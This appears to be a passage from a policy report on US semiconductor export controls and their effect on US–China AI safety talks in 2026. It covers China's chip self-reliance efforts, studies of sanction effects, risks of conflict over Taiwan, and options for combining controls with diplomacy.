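Most official remarks about the 2026 talks don't mention chips. On 28 September Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an important way to make AI's benefits widely available and said China was willing to continue it (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). At the dinner in New York where Bessent spoke in November, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked for more cooperation in trade, science and technology. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports no chip-related condition on that request. After the Beijing summit, a Fudan University commentary (2026) described the long-term prospects for AI cooperation as "promising", despite what it called intensifying competition in advanced technology.

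These statements are weaker evidence than they look. An ambassador at a gala dinner has no reason to bring up export controls, and all of the remarks came before the November rule. Guo also described the dialogue as part of building a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". MOFCOM used the same phrase on 19 November, right after objecting to the new restrictions. Beijing has so far chosen not to link the dialogue explicitly to the restrictions, but it could do so at any time by declaring that a country which cuts off China's computing power has shown neither fairness nor respect.

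### Other reasons for the thin results

American policy explains much of the lack of cooperation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed a joint declaration and the United States refused to. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Even if China had been eager to accept binding limits, it would have had no American partner to sign them with. Yet Trump's hostility to regulation can't explain the Geneva talks under Biden, whose officials wanted rules at home but got only one meeting, after which each government issued its own readout. It also hasn't prevented talks. Kyle Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve them, though Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. To the extent that the restrictions preserve that lead, they may have made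 Washington more willing to talk, whatever their effect on Beijing.

It is hard to judge what the talks achieved because neither government has published an agenda, a list of experts or the text on the incident channel. Officials may have exchanged useful information about testing in September, or they may have said nothing of substance. If they did exchange useful information, both governments had reasons to keep quiet about it. Beijing doesn't want to appear to be taking lessons from the US, and in Washington, a Congress that is hostile to China might object.

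The two governments also have partly different worries about AI. Both fear that terrorists and criminals will misuse it, which South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) gives as a reason for the dialogue. They agree less about whether AI might escape human control, and what to do about it. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears alone don't justify restricting it (SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*). He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. That exception covers much of what Western safety researchers fear, so he is closer to them than his emphasis on development suggests, but both he and Trump are far from accepting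 a general slowdown.

The lack of any ambitious American proposal is the best of these explanations for what happened in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted before the Beijing summit that official dialogue on AI had earned "appropriate skepticism", but thought the administration was right to put the subject on the agenda because models that find software flaws can be misused wherever they are built. An alert line and an exchange of testing methods are modest requests, and Beijing has agreed to them in principle. Resentment over chips would matter much more if Washington asked to count Chinese processors. There is no public record of such a request, so nobody knows how Beijing would answer.

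## Do the restrictions push China to compete harder in technology?

The chip restrictions deny Chinese companies computing power, which slows their work on AI. They may also lead Beijing and Chinese companies to spend more on replacing foreign technology than they otherwise would. The shortage is clear from figures on chips, but the extra effort is much harder to measure because nobody can observe what China would have done without the restrictions, and it was already trying hard to replace foreign technology before October 2022.

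### State money before and after 2022

China's central government set up its main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 with $21 billion, and added $35 billion in 2019. CSIS reports that local governments created 15 funds worth another $25 billion. In July 2020 the State Council exempted most chip companies from most import duties and profit taxes. Xi had already said in November 2018 that foreign protectionism was forcing China onto the road of self-reliance, though state media cut the word "self-reliance" from their international editions.

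The fund's third phase, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or $47.5 billion, according to Fortune (2024). Korea JoongAng Daily's *China backs chipmakers as 'one team,' while Korean firms go it alone* puts the earlier phases at 138.7 billion and 204 billion yuan, so the third was about as large as both together. The US controls may explain only part of its size. The phases came five years apart, and the second was already 47% larger than the first. Another 47% increase would have produced a third phase of about 300 billion yuan, which very roughly leaves only 44 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, to be explained by events after 2019. Two earlier phases are too few to establish a trend, but they show how easily one can credit the controls with money that Beijing would have spent anyway.

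State money has not simply kept rising, either. PolicyCN's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* cites Caixin's view that the fund's sales of chip shares in 2026 mark the end of a decade of subsidies. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* instead describes a shift from subsidies to part-ownership, and gives the example of China Life, the country's largest insurer, which committed nearly 5 billion yuan to a chip fund in June 2026. The second reading seems better, because the Big Fund's oldest phase is selling mature investments while its newest phase invests in technologies that foreigners could withhold.

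The memory-chip maker CXMT shows how long state investors can wait for a return. The city of Hefei paid for about 80% of its first project in 2016. From 2023 to 2025, CXMT lost 21.13 billion yuan while spending 185.2 billion yuan, about twice its revenue, on research and equipment, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. By 2025 it was the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and in summer 2026 it raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange. Few private investors would have waited that long. But Hefei invested six years before the first chip controls, so the controls did not prompt its original investment.

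The Chinese government's plan for electronics manufacturing, published on 15 September 2026, puts chips first among the tasks for strengthening basic industry. It covers the whole supply chain from design software to materials and sets a goal of "solving choke points", according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*. Bresnick reports that officials have also told chip factories to buy half their tools from Chinese manufacturers.

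### How many AI chips China can make

Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN. Its AI chip revenue should reach about $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). In September Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by nine months, but admitted it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

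SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does at a similar generation, Tom's Hardware notes. Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes vary widely:

- Exame's *China amplia produção de chips para IA* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, gives fewer than 20,000 and a target of 100,000 within two years.
- UDN, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives about 30,000 a month in 2025.
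- SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated 45,000 a month for SMIC alone by the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

They may define "advanced" differently. Nikkei Asia and the Wall Street Journal both report a target of 500,000 by 2030, which looks very ambitious. SemiAnalysis's forecast implies growth of a third each year, which would bring SMIC to only about 190,000 by then.

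Memory may be a tighter limit than wafers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024, limits Huawei's output. With only Chinese-made memory, that output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. So perhaps three quarters of Huawei's 2026 output depends on stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei also depended on foreign processors, and had been using up a stockpile of chips made at TSMC.

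Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, instead blames the shortage on limited advanced manufacturing capacity. UDN reports that he told investors Chinese AI chips are only two years behind American ones and that the main problem through 2028 is making enough of them. He expects the shortage to ease considerably in about five years. He had reason to sound optimistic to investors, so his forecast deserves some skepticism, but he and Epoch AI both expect Chinese developers to be short of chips for several years.

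The brokerage Bernstein estimates that China's AI computing power in 2025 was 14% of the American total, UDN reports. That would make the US lead about sevenfold, while 80,000 Hours reports a sixteenfold lead. The two estimates would put China's share of the two countries' combined computing power between 6% and 12%, and its share of the world's lower still. On either estimate, China's extra effort has not come close to making up for the chips it can't buy.

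### The controls brought Huawei customers

The restrictions probably changed the behaviour of Chinese buyers more than that of the state. Government money could help Huawei develop a chip but couldn't easily make Alibaba prefer it to Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia supplied the vast majority of Chinese cloud companies' AI chips until about eighteen months earlier, and that its share has since fallen to zero. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent now order from Huawei. Smaller chip designers have gained too. Between 2024 and 2025, Hygon's revenue grew by 45% a year and Cambricon's tripled, according to Exame.

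Customers also help improve a chip by writing software for it and finding its faults. DeepSeek tuned its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to the model. Once developers have done this work for Ascend, they have less reason to return to Nvidia if the restrictions end.

Triolo thinks the controls have clearly sped up the development of Chinese alternatives, and says Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones outside China. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also concludes that the controls are making China's push more unified and urgent. Bresnick thinks stricter controls would add little to that push. His view is more persuasive for the government, whose goals barely changed, but Triolo's is more persuasive for companies, which could ignore those goals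 as long as they could buy Nvidia's chips. The controls aren't the only reason companies stopped ignoring them, since Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200.

### What comparisons between companies find

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of US controls by comparing affected Chinese companies with similar unaffected ones. The usual method is called difference in differences. If patents at the affected companies rise from 10 to 20 a year while those at the others rise from 10 to 16, the estimated effect is 4 more patents a year, since the affected companies would presumably have gained 6 without the controls.

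The best evidence of faster innovation comes from a 2007 rule in which BIS restricted exports to China of civilian goods that could help its military. BIS had drafted a list of 77 product categories and dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported goods on the final list with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value, and other foreign suppliers didn't make up the loss. The affected companies' spending on research and development rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the controlled goods.

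The comparison is unusually clean because both groups bought goods that BIS had considered restricting. But the groups still differ, since BIS dropped goods partly because they mattered less to the military or were easier to get elsewhere. The comparison is also better evidence about incentives than about lithography. A company may try as hard to replace ASML's most advanced machine, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, as it once tried to replace a controlled component, but analysts cited in UDN think China will need at least ten years to match today's technology.

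Studies disagree on whether the Entity List, which restricts companies instead of products, leads those companies to do more R&D. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listing raises a company's R&D intensity by 16.58% in the following year, partly through government subsidies. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, think such results may be misleading because earlier studies often measured R&D intensity as R&D divided by total assets, which also rises when a company shrinks. For example, if a company spends 10 on R&D and its assets fall from 100 to 86, its intensity rises from 10% to 11.6%, an increase of about 16%, without any additional research. Hayakawa and Yang matched listed companies with similar ones from 2015 to 2022 and found that the listed companies had lower assets but no significant change in R&D spending.

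Huawei isn't a clear exception, because its listing in 2019 didn't obviously speed up its R&D spending. That spending grew by about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018, then by about 12% a year from 2018 to 2022, rising from 101.5 billion yuan to 161.5 billion.

*Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) finds that companies added to the list between 2013 and 2019 filed 9.9% fewer patents than matched companies, or 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality. The entire decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Chinese companies in fields that used the sanctioned technologies also patented less, while those in fields that supplied them patented slightly more.

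*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) finds that US export-control listing reduces a company's revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but doesn't significantly affect its solvency. The data can't show whether listed companies moved business to new affiliates, and if many did, the real losses are smaller than these estimates.

| Study | Companies affected by | Main result |
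|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The 2007 product controls | R&D spending up 49.1%; patents up 41.3% |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | The Entity List | R&D intensity up 16.58% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | The Entity List | No significant change in R&D spending |
| Cao and colleagues | The Entity List | Patents down 9.9% |
| Albertson and colleagues | The Entity List | Revenue down 58% |

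These findings conflict less than they appear to. A product control takes away an input but leaves the buyer free to work with foreigners on everything else, whereas a listing can also cause a company to lose its foreign research partners. Suppliers gain under both kinds of control, as we would expect if Chinese buyers turned to them. The chip restrictions combine product controls with listings, so they probably hurt listed companies such as Huawei directly while creating a market for Chinese makers of tools, memory and materials.

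None of the five studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 chip controls. Their method would also miss a national effort that helped every company, because the comparison group would benefit too. If Beijing responded to the controls by subsidising the whole chip industry, the estimates would understate how much the controls pushed China forward.

### How much comes from hostility, and how much from scarcity?

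Part of China's additional effort is a response to shortages. A cloud company that can't get Nvidia chips will buy Huawei's, whatever caused the shortage. Perceived hostility also makes buyers avoid foreign chips that are available today, because they fear losing them later.

Washington's decision to allow sales of the H20 and then the H200 is a rough test of whether scarcity or mistrust drives China's push to develop its own chips. Renewed supply should weaken that push if scarcity is the only cause, but it won't do much about mistrust. Chinese companies behaved as if scarcity were their main problem, but Beijing discouraged them from buying. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned large users of AI that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor, according to UDN.

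Scarcity probably explains most of the change among companies, while distrust explains more of what the government does. The test is imperfect because Washington never offered Nvidia's newest chips, and a government can protect a domestic industry without feeling threatened. Beijing already wanted its own chip industry, and US hostility seems to have made that goal more urgent, but mainly after the ZTE case of 2018. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power will probably increase scarcity more than distrust, since Beijing presumably has little trust left in Washington on chips.

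CSIS reports that in April 2020 Xi went beyond self-reliance and called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China, so that it could deter other countries from cutting off its supplies. China put this into practice with its rare-earth controls in 2025. The controls were an aggressive step by a government that expects to lose access to foreign goods, but they were still an economic measure.

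### Could the pressure lead to war?

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that whether a state that relies on trade turns to force depends on what it expects to happen to that trade. If it expects markets to stay open, it has good reason to stay peaceful. If it expects others to cut it off, and to grow weaker as a result, it may prefer to act while it still can. His theory differs from the usual liberal argument that trade makes war less likely because both sides profit from peace, and from the usual realist argument that dependence on others makes a state insecure.

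A simple version of the idea is:

Expected value of trade = q × B − (1 − q) × C

where q is the chance that trade stays open, B is the gain if it does, and C is the loss from a cut-off. With invented values of 10 for B and 30 for C, a state that is 90% sure of open trade expects a gain of 6 (9 − 3). At 50% it expects a loss of 10 (5 − 15), even if not a single shipment has stopped yet. A negative value doesn't make war worthwhile by itself, since war has its own costs, but it makes peace less attractive.

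Copeland's theory fits Japan in 1941 well, and critics of the chip restrictions often cite that case. Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and got around four fifths of its oil from the United States. When its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japanese assets. Japan could still apply for licences to buy American oil, but officials didn't release the money to pay for it, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies also stopped supplying oil. Japan had enough for two years at most. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor, and within months it had seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

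China has far better substitutes for the restricted chips than Japan had for oil. Japan's attempt to make synthetic fuel fell far short of its needs, and its navy couldn't sail without oil. A Chinese developer without the best Nvidia chips can use Huawei's, rent computing power that the rules still allow, or write more efficient software. It ends up with a slower or more expensive model. The rest of the economy keeps running on ordinary chips, most of which the US doesn't restrict.

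A stockpile of AI chips also lasts longer than a stockpile of oil, because using a chip doesn't consume it. Chips keep working for years, though they fall further behind newer ones. Stocks of parts for making new chips, such as foreign memory, do run out, but this slows the growth of China's computing power without shutting down what it already has.

Japan's leaders knew they would be weaker every month they waited. China's chip output is growing, and if Liang is right about capacity, waiting five years will help it. This is probably the biggest difference between the two cases, but it is also the one most likely to change. If a lead in AI starts to compound, as Amodei expects, Chinese leaders could conclude that a temporary shortage would leave them permanently behind. They would then be closer to the position Copeland describes, even while Huawei was making more chips each year.

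Force would also get China much less than it got Japan, which could pump oil from the fields it captured. If China captured TSMC's factories in Taiwan, it probably couldn't run them, because they would still need foreign chemicals, spare parts, software and engineers, and ASML could stop servicing the machines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its most advanced machines remotely.

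### Do Taiwan's chip plants make war more likely?

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea of a "silicon shield", which holds that Taiwan's chip factories protect it because China, like everyone else, needs their products. The restrictions may weaken this protection. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued that because China is cut off from TSMC's best chips, it would lose less if a war destroyed the factories. American AI companies would lose much more than China, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. The November 2026 rule strengthens his argument, because it also puts Chinese chip designers' own orders at TSMC in doubt.

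Thompson's point is sound, but advanced chips are a small part of what restrains Beijing. China still buys older and licensed chips from Taiwan. A war would also endanger its trade with most of its largest customers, and losing would endanger the Communist Party's hold on power. Beijing's claim to the island doesn't depend on chips either, since it is decades older than TSMC. The restrictions therefore probably raise the risk of war over Taiwan slightly, by giving China less to lose there. They would raise it more if Chinese leaders came to believe both that AI would decide the balance of power and that China could never catch up, because destroying the factories would then hurt the United States more than China, even if China captured nothing usable.

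## How could Washington restrict chips and still negotiate with Beijing on AI?

American experts disagree about how chip restrictions affect AI diplomacy. Some would keep or tighten them because they expect Beijing to negotiate seriously only when it is well behind. Some would loosen them, either in exchange for safety commitments or to restore trust. Others would keep chips out of the safety talks altogether. The news site Domino Theory described the split in May 2026, just after Washington and Beijing agreed to hold an AI dialogue.

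Washington can tighten chip controls while keeping them separate from AI talks, and it tried to in November 2026. Bessent had pushed for the remote-access rule for months while preparing to discuss AI safety with He Lifeng, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

### Negotiating from a lead

The fullest case for tightening comes from Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council. He argues in four steps:

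1. China is about eight months behind and believes it can catch up, so it won't accept limits that would cost it the chance.
2. Tighter controls could stretch the gap to 18 or 24 months.
3. If Beijing saw the gap growing and feared what American AI could do to it, it would want limits on American AI, even modest ones, and would have to accept limits itself.
4. It would also be likelier to keep its word, because the United States could use its better models to catch and punish cheating.

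Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that a close race is dangerous in itself. Companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Bessent made a simpler version of the argument when he told CNBC that the two sides wouldn't be having the same discussions if China were ahead.

The main objection to this strategy is that it antagonises the government it is supposed to draw into negotiations. According to Domino Theory, Triolo wrote that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes would make technical safety talks "harder, not easier". China's state-run Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that Anthropic had advised Washington to slow China down when the company should have called for dialogue.

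McGuire can reply that anger hasn't kept Beijing from negotiating so far. Beijing rejected Amodei's plan in mid-September and sent He Lifeng to talk about AI within days. But McGuire also reports that leading Chinese military strategists think Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A government that drew this lesson would be especially reluctant to sign anything while it was behind. China's record on nuclear arms control is mixed. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, when its arsenal was much smaller than the American one, but it has never ratified the treaty. It has also refused to join US–Russian arms talks on the ground that its arsenal is so much smaller.

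McGuire's strategy also needs time to work. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions Anthropic's assumption that the decisive actions all fall within about two years, and notes that Amodei's date for transformative AI has slipped from 2026–27 to 2028. If the contest lasts much longer, China may make enough of its own chips to shrink the US lead before that lead persuades anyone. The gap also depends on more than chip controls. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind, not six or seven, if it couldn't copy American companies' models and methods.

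### Paying with chips

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls in 2022. He began to doubt them when DeepSeek produced a good model despite them, as he explains in a podcast with McGuire (Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*). He now calls the controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider easing them in return for a safety pact. If the controls gain the United States only three to six months, as he believes, it would give up little by easing them. The Wire China reports that he wants an agreement like those Washington and Moscow reached on nuclear weapons.

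Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls the general approach a "strategy of leverage" and says the strategy's supporters include promoters of international AI safety standards. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* goes further and proposes a treaty that would restrict AI development only when models came close to posing global threats. Both countries would accept the same oversight of computing power, and shared rules would replace American hardware controls.

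Some evidence suggests that Beijing would be interested. Former Biden officials say that Chinese delegates in Geneva in 2024 tied progress on AI safety to removing the controls (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026).

If Washington eased chip restrictions in exchange for safety promises, China could break those promises the next day, perhaps without anyone noticing, and still use the chips for years. McGuire says that loosening the restrictions would gamble American security on China's goodwill. It is also unclear which chips Beijing would accept in such a trade, since it turned down most of the H200s it could have had.

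Washington could reduce the first problem by offering rented computing power instead of chips. McGuire concedes in the podcast that an American provider can cut off a Chinese customer, which gives Washington more control than it has over an exported chip. Mallaby doubts that a provider would always know which customers were Chinese. The November 2026 rule helps with this abroad by requiring suppliers to find out who uses large data centres. BIS could therefore license computing power for Chinese companies one year at a time and make each renewal depend on safety inspections. Beijing would dislike depending on American providers and might value the offer less, but neither side would have to trust the other for more than a year.

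Loosening the controls only to restore trust is less promising. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 chips after Washington eased its limits on them, probably in part because it doubted the change would last.

### Keeping the two subjects apart

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices, without a negotiated deal. The exchange would cover cyberattacks, misuse of AI for weapons and unreliable systems, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. A column in Jewish World Review calls on governments to keep safety talks separate from economic competition so that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". McGuire, who wants more export controls, also wants them kept off the agenda.

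The best argument for keeping chip restrictions separate from negotiations is that both governments have already done it. The Korea Times reports that Greer, the US trade representative, said nobody raised export controls in the AI talks in New York in September 2026, and that neither government's early account of that week's summit mentioned them. After the November rule, the Fudan University scholar Zhao Minghao said that Beijing was keeping the new curbs separate from the trade truce, though it kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further (The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

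Unofficial talks can help the two governments reach agreements even while chip restrictions are in place. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that years of quiet meetings between experts made the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons possible. Those years included the first chip controls and their tightening in October 2023.

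But Washington can't keep chip restrictions out of the talks by itself. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "will certainly bring them up", because the restrictions are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. Beijing may also suspect that safety talks serve the same purpose as the restrictions. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to the Jewish World Review column.

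Whether Washington can keep chip restrictions separate from AI talks probably depends on what the talks cover. The two governments can set up an emergency line or compare ways of testing models without mentioning chips, but they can't agree on how much computing power each country may use to train a model without discussing who has which chips. Beijing would then have good reason to ask why it should accept a limit from a country that already limits it. Keeping the issues separate is therefore the sensible approach to the 2026 talks, but if the talks become more ambitious, Washington will find it hard to avoid offering something in return.

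### The same control, presented differently

BIS can make a control less provocative without changing what it restricts, for example by warning Beijing first. Reuters reported in October 2023 that US officials had privately told China to expect tighter chip rules that month. Beijing still protested and restricted graphite, but Xi agreed to AI talks at his summit with Biden a few weeks later. The warning probably helped a little, although both governments wanted the summit anyway. Notice also gives buyers time to stockpile. Rhodium Group notes that China built up supplies of high-bandwidth memory while Washington was slow to close loopholes. A private warning of a few days gives buyers less time than a public one of several months, and a grace period for existing customers reduces disruption without letting new customers buy.

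It makes more sense for BIS to publish rule changes on a fixed date each year, so that nobody can read a message into the date. BIS published the November rule hours before Trump left for Asia, which looked like a slight. Publishing it a week after the summit could have looked like a betrayal, as the Affiliates Rule did when it followed the Madrid talks. Trump and Xi were also due to meet four times in 2026, in May, September, November and December. If BIS had avoided publishing within a month of any of these meetings, then between mid-April and mid-January it could have published only during the roughly ten weeks from mid-June to late August.

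Predictable thresholds help for a similar reason. Washington restricted the H20 by letter even though the chip met every published limit, which taught Beijing that complying offers no protection. A stable formula would also help the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies have to plan around American rules. Chatham House complains that they have faced the "worst of both worlds", with the White House relaxing controls on some chips while Congress pushed to tighten them.

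Washington could also settle on one purpose for its chip controls. Beijing would most easily tolerate a purely military purpose, but only if the controls matched it. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes export controls turning from a narrow security tool into an instrument of trade policy. If officials say that controls protect national security and then offer them in trade talks, Beijing will assume that all of them are negotiable and push to have them lifted. Greer's statement in September that national security controls were "off the table" was useful, but it would have been more convincing if other officials hadn't described the H20 ban as a bargaining chip the year before.

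Unclear promises may do the most damage. According to The Korea Times, Triolo says Chinese officials regard any new control as a breach of the Busan truce and had probably sought assurances about this in September. MOFCOM made a similar complaint about the November rule, although no published text contains such a promise. Washington could commit to a standstill on new controls for a fixed period, with a stated exception for smuggling and evasion, or tell Beijing plainly that it has promised nothing. A standstill would leave newly discovered loopholes open for months, a serious drawback if AI is advancing as fast as Amodei thinks. But the present arrangement gives Washington no lasting restraint from Beijing and still lets Beijing accuse Washington of cheating.

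### A limit that moves

The 2023 rule restricts chips above a fixed TPP of 4,800, however good chips become elsewhere. As American chips improve, China falls further behind without further action by BIS, which was part of the plan. McGuire said in the podcast that the controls were meant to hurt more over time, as leading models needed more chips.

Washington could use a sliding scale, which raises the limit on chip exports as technology improves. Rhodium Group describes a version tied to Chinese chips, in which Nvidia may sell better products as Huawei's improve. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* favours this version and recommends that the United States keep a fixed advantage in computing power instead of the largest possible one. Another version ties the limit to American chips. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026) mentions reports that the Trump administration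 was considering allowing exports of chips one generation behind the latest.

The following example shows how far these can diverge. Its numbers are invented, apart from the 4,800 threshold. Suppose the best American chip has a TPP of 16,000, about the same as an H100, and a new generation doubles that figure every two years. The best Chinese chip starts at 6,000, and its TPP rises by 50% every two years.

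| Year | Best US chip | Frozen limit | Limit one generation behind the best US chip | Limit set at the best Chinese chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 32,000 | 4,800 | 16,000 | 9,000 |
| 4 | 64,000 | 4,800 | 32,000 | 13,500 |
| 6 | 128,000 | 4,800 | 64,000 | 20,250 |

In year 0, the best American chip is 3.3 times as powerful as the best one China may buy under the frozen limit, and by year 6 it is almost 27 times as powerful. If the limit stays one generation behind, the ratio is always 2. If it follows Chinese chips, the ratio grows from 2.7 to 6.3.

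A fixed gap between chips doesn't guarantee a fixed lead in AI, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. In year 4, two million chips at 32,000 provide as much computing power on paper as one million at 64,000. AI Frontiers makes this point about the H200, which many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still used when newer chips were on sale. A sliding scale therefore needs a cap on volume. If China could buy only 500,000 of the older chips for every million of the best ones that American companies bought, the American companies would gain four times as much computing power.

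The January 2026 rule on the H200 has a volume cap and a fixed performance limit. BIS raised that limit once, to a total processing performance of 21,000, and it stays there until BIS writes another rule.

A sliding scale is attractive for diplomacy because Beijing would know in advance that the limit would rise, and could see that Washington didn't intend to keep China at the 2022 level forever. The two governments could also negotiate over the size of the gap. For example, Washington could keep China two generations behind and offer to reduce the gap to one in exchange for inspections.

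Rhodium Group makes a strong case that tying the limit to Chinese chips would give Beijing another reason to subsidise Huawei, because each improvement in Huawei's chips would force Washington to relax its controls further. Tying the limit to American chips would remove that incentive, but China would then get better chips every two years even if its own industry made no progress. Either version would also give Washington a new way to offend Beijing, since skipping a scheduled increase would look like a new restriction. A sliding scale for chips would not change the limits on chipmaking equipment, where a frozen limit may matter more to Beijing.

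### What the Cold War shows

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports of computers, machine tools and other strategic goods to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. During those years, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline and partially ban nuclear tests in 1963, to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, and to destroy a whole class of shorter-range missiles in 1987.

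Washington's export controls and its arms talks with Moscow clashed most visibly in 1987, when news broke that a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union machines that helped its navy make quieter submarine propellers. That summer, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Reagan and Gorbachev still signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December.

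So a government can negotiate about a shared danger with a rival that denies it technology. The Cold War comparison also supports keeping export controls and AI talks separate, because different officials handled CoCom and arms control in different places. But it doesn't rule out that loosening controls could help, since Washington expanded trade with Moscow in the early 1970s while negotiating the first missile limits.

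The Cold War record does not clearly support negotiating from a lead either. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. It accepted the test ban in 1963, when it had far fewer warheads than the United States, and the missile limits of 1972, when it had roughly caught up. McGuire gives most of the credit for the 1963 ban to the Cuban Missile Crisis nine months earlier, and points out that China's leaders have had no such scare.

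The Cold War comparison is weakest on chips, because a serious AI treaty would probably limit the use of the same advanced chips that Washington withholds. CoCom could deny Moscow a computer without interfering with a treaty on missiles. Cold War negotiators could also verify the 1972 limits with satellites, which photographed missile silos without anyone's permission. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not how many chips are inside or what they are training. And the Soviet Union had no equivalent of China's rare earths, so Washington could tighten CoCom's rules without worrying that American car factories would run out of magnets.

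### Whether Beijing can believe an American offer

If Washington offers Beijing access to chips in exchange for concessions on AI, Congress could undermine the deal, as it did with a Cold War trade agreement. In 1972 the Nixon administration signed an agreement that promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs, which required Congress's approval. Congress then made the tariffs conditional on freer emigration, and in January 1975 Moscow refused to put the agreement into force.

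A president has more freedom with chips, because BIS can grant licences and suspend its own rules without a vote. But Congress can take this freedom away. The Korea Times reports that senators have added the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which improves the act's chances of becoming law. The act would require Japan and the Netherlands to align more closely with American limits on chipmaking equipment. A president could veto the act only by vetoing the whole defence bill, and when Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him.

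The administration is also divided. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bessent, Rubio and Greer wanted tougher chip controls, while Lutnick, whose department writes them, wanted looser ones. Hours before the rule came out, Trump said of the dispute that one side didn't want to "insult China" and the other wanted to do what was necessary, and that neither was right or wrong. Chinese officials have noticed the split. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that US agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was being patient while Washington tried to decide what it wanted (The Straits Times). The division also makes it harder for Washington to negotiate, since Beijing has little reason to make concessions to officials who may later be overruled.

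Allies limit what Washington can offer and what it can threaten. If Trump offered China better lithography machines, ASML would still need licences from the Dutch government. If he threatened to cut off servicing of the machines China already has, he would need Dutch and Japanese cooperation, or would have to force those governments to comply, which would strain the alliance.

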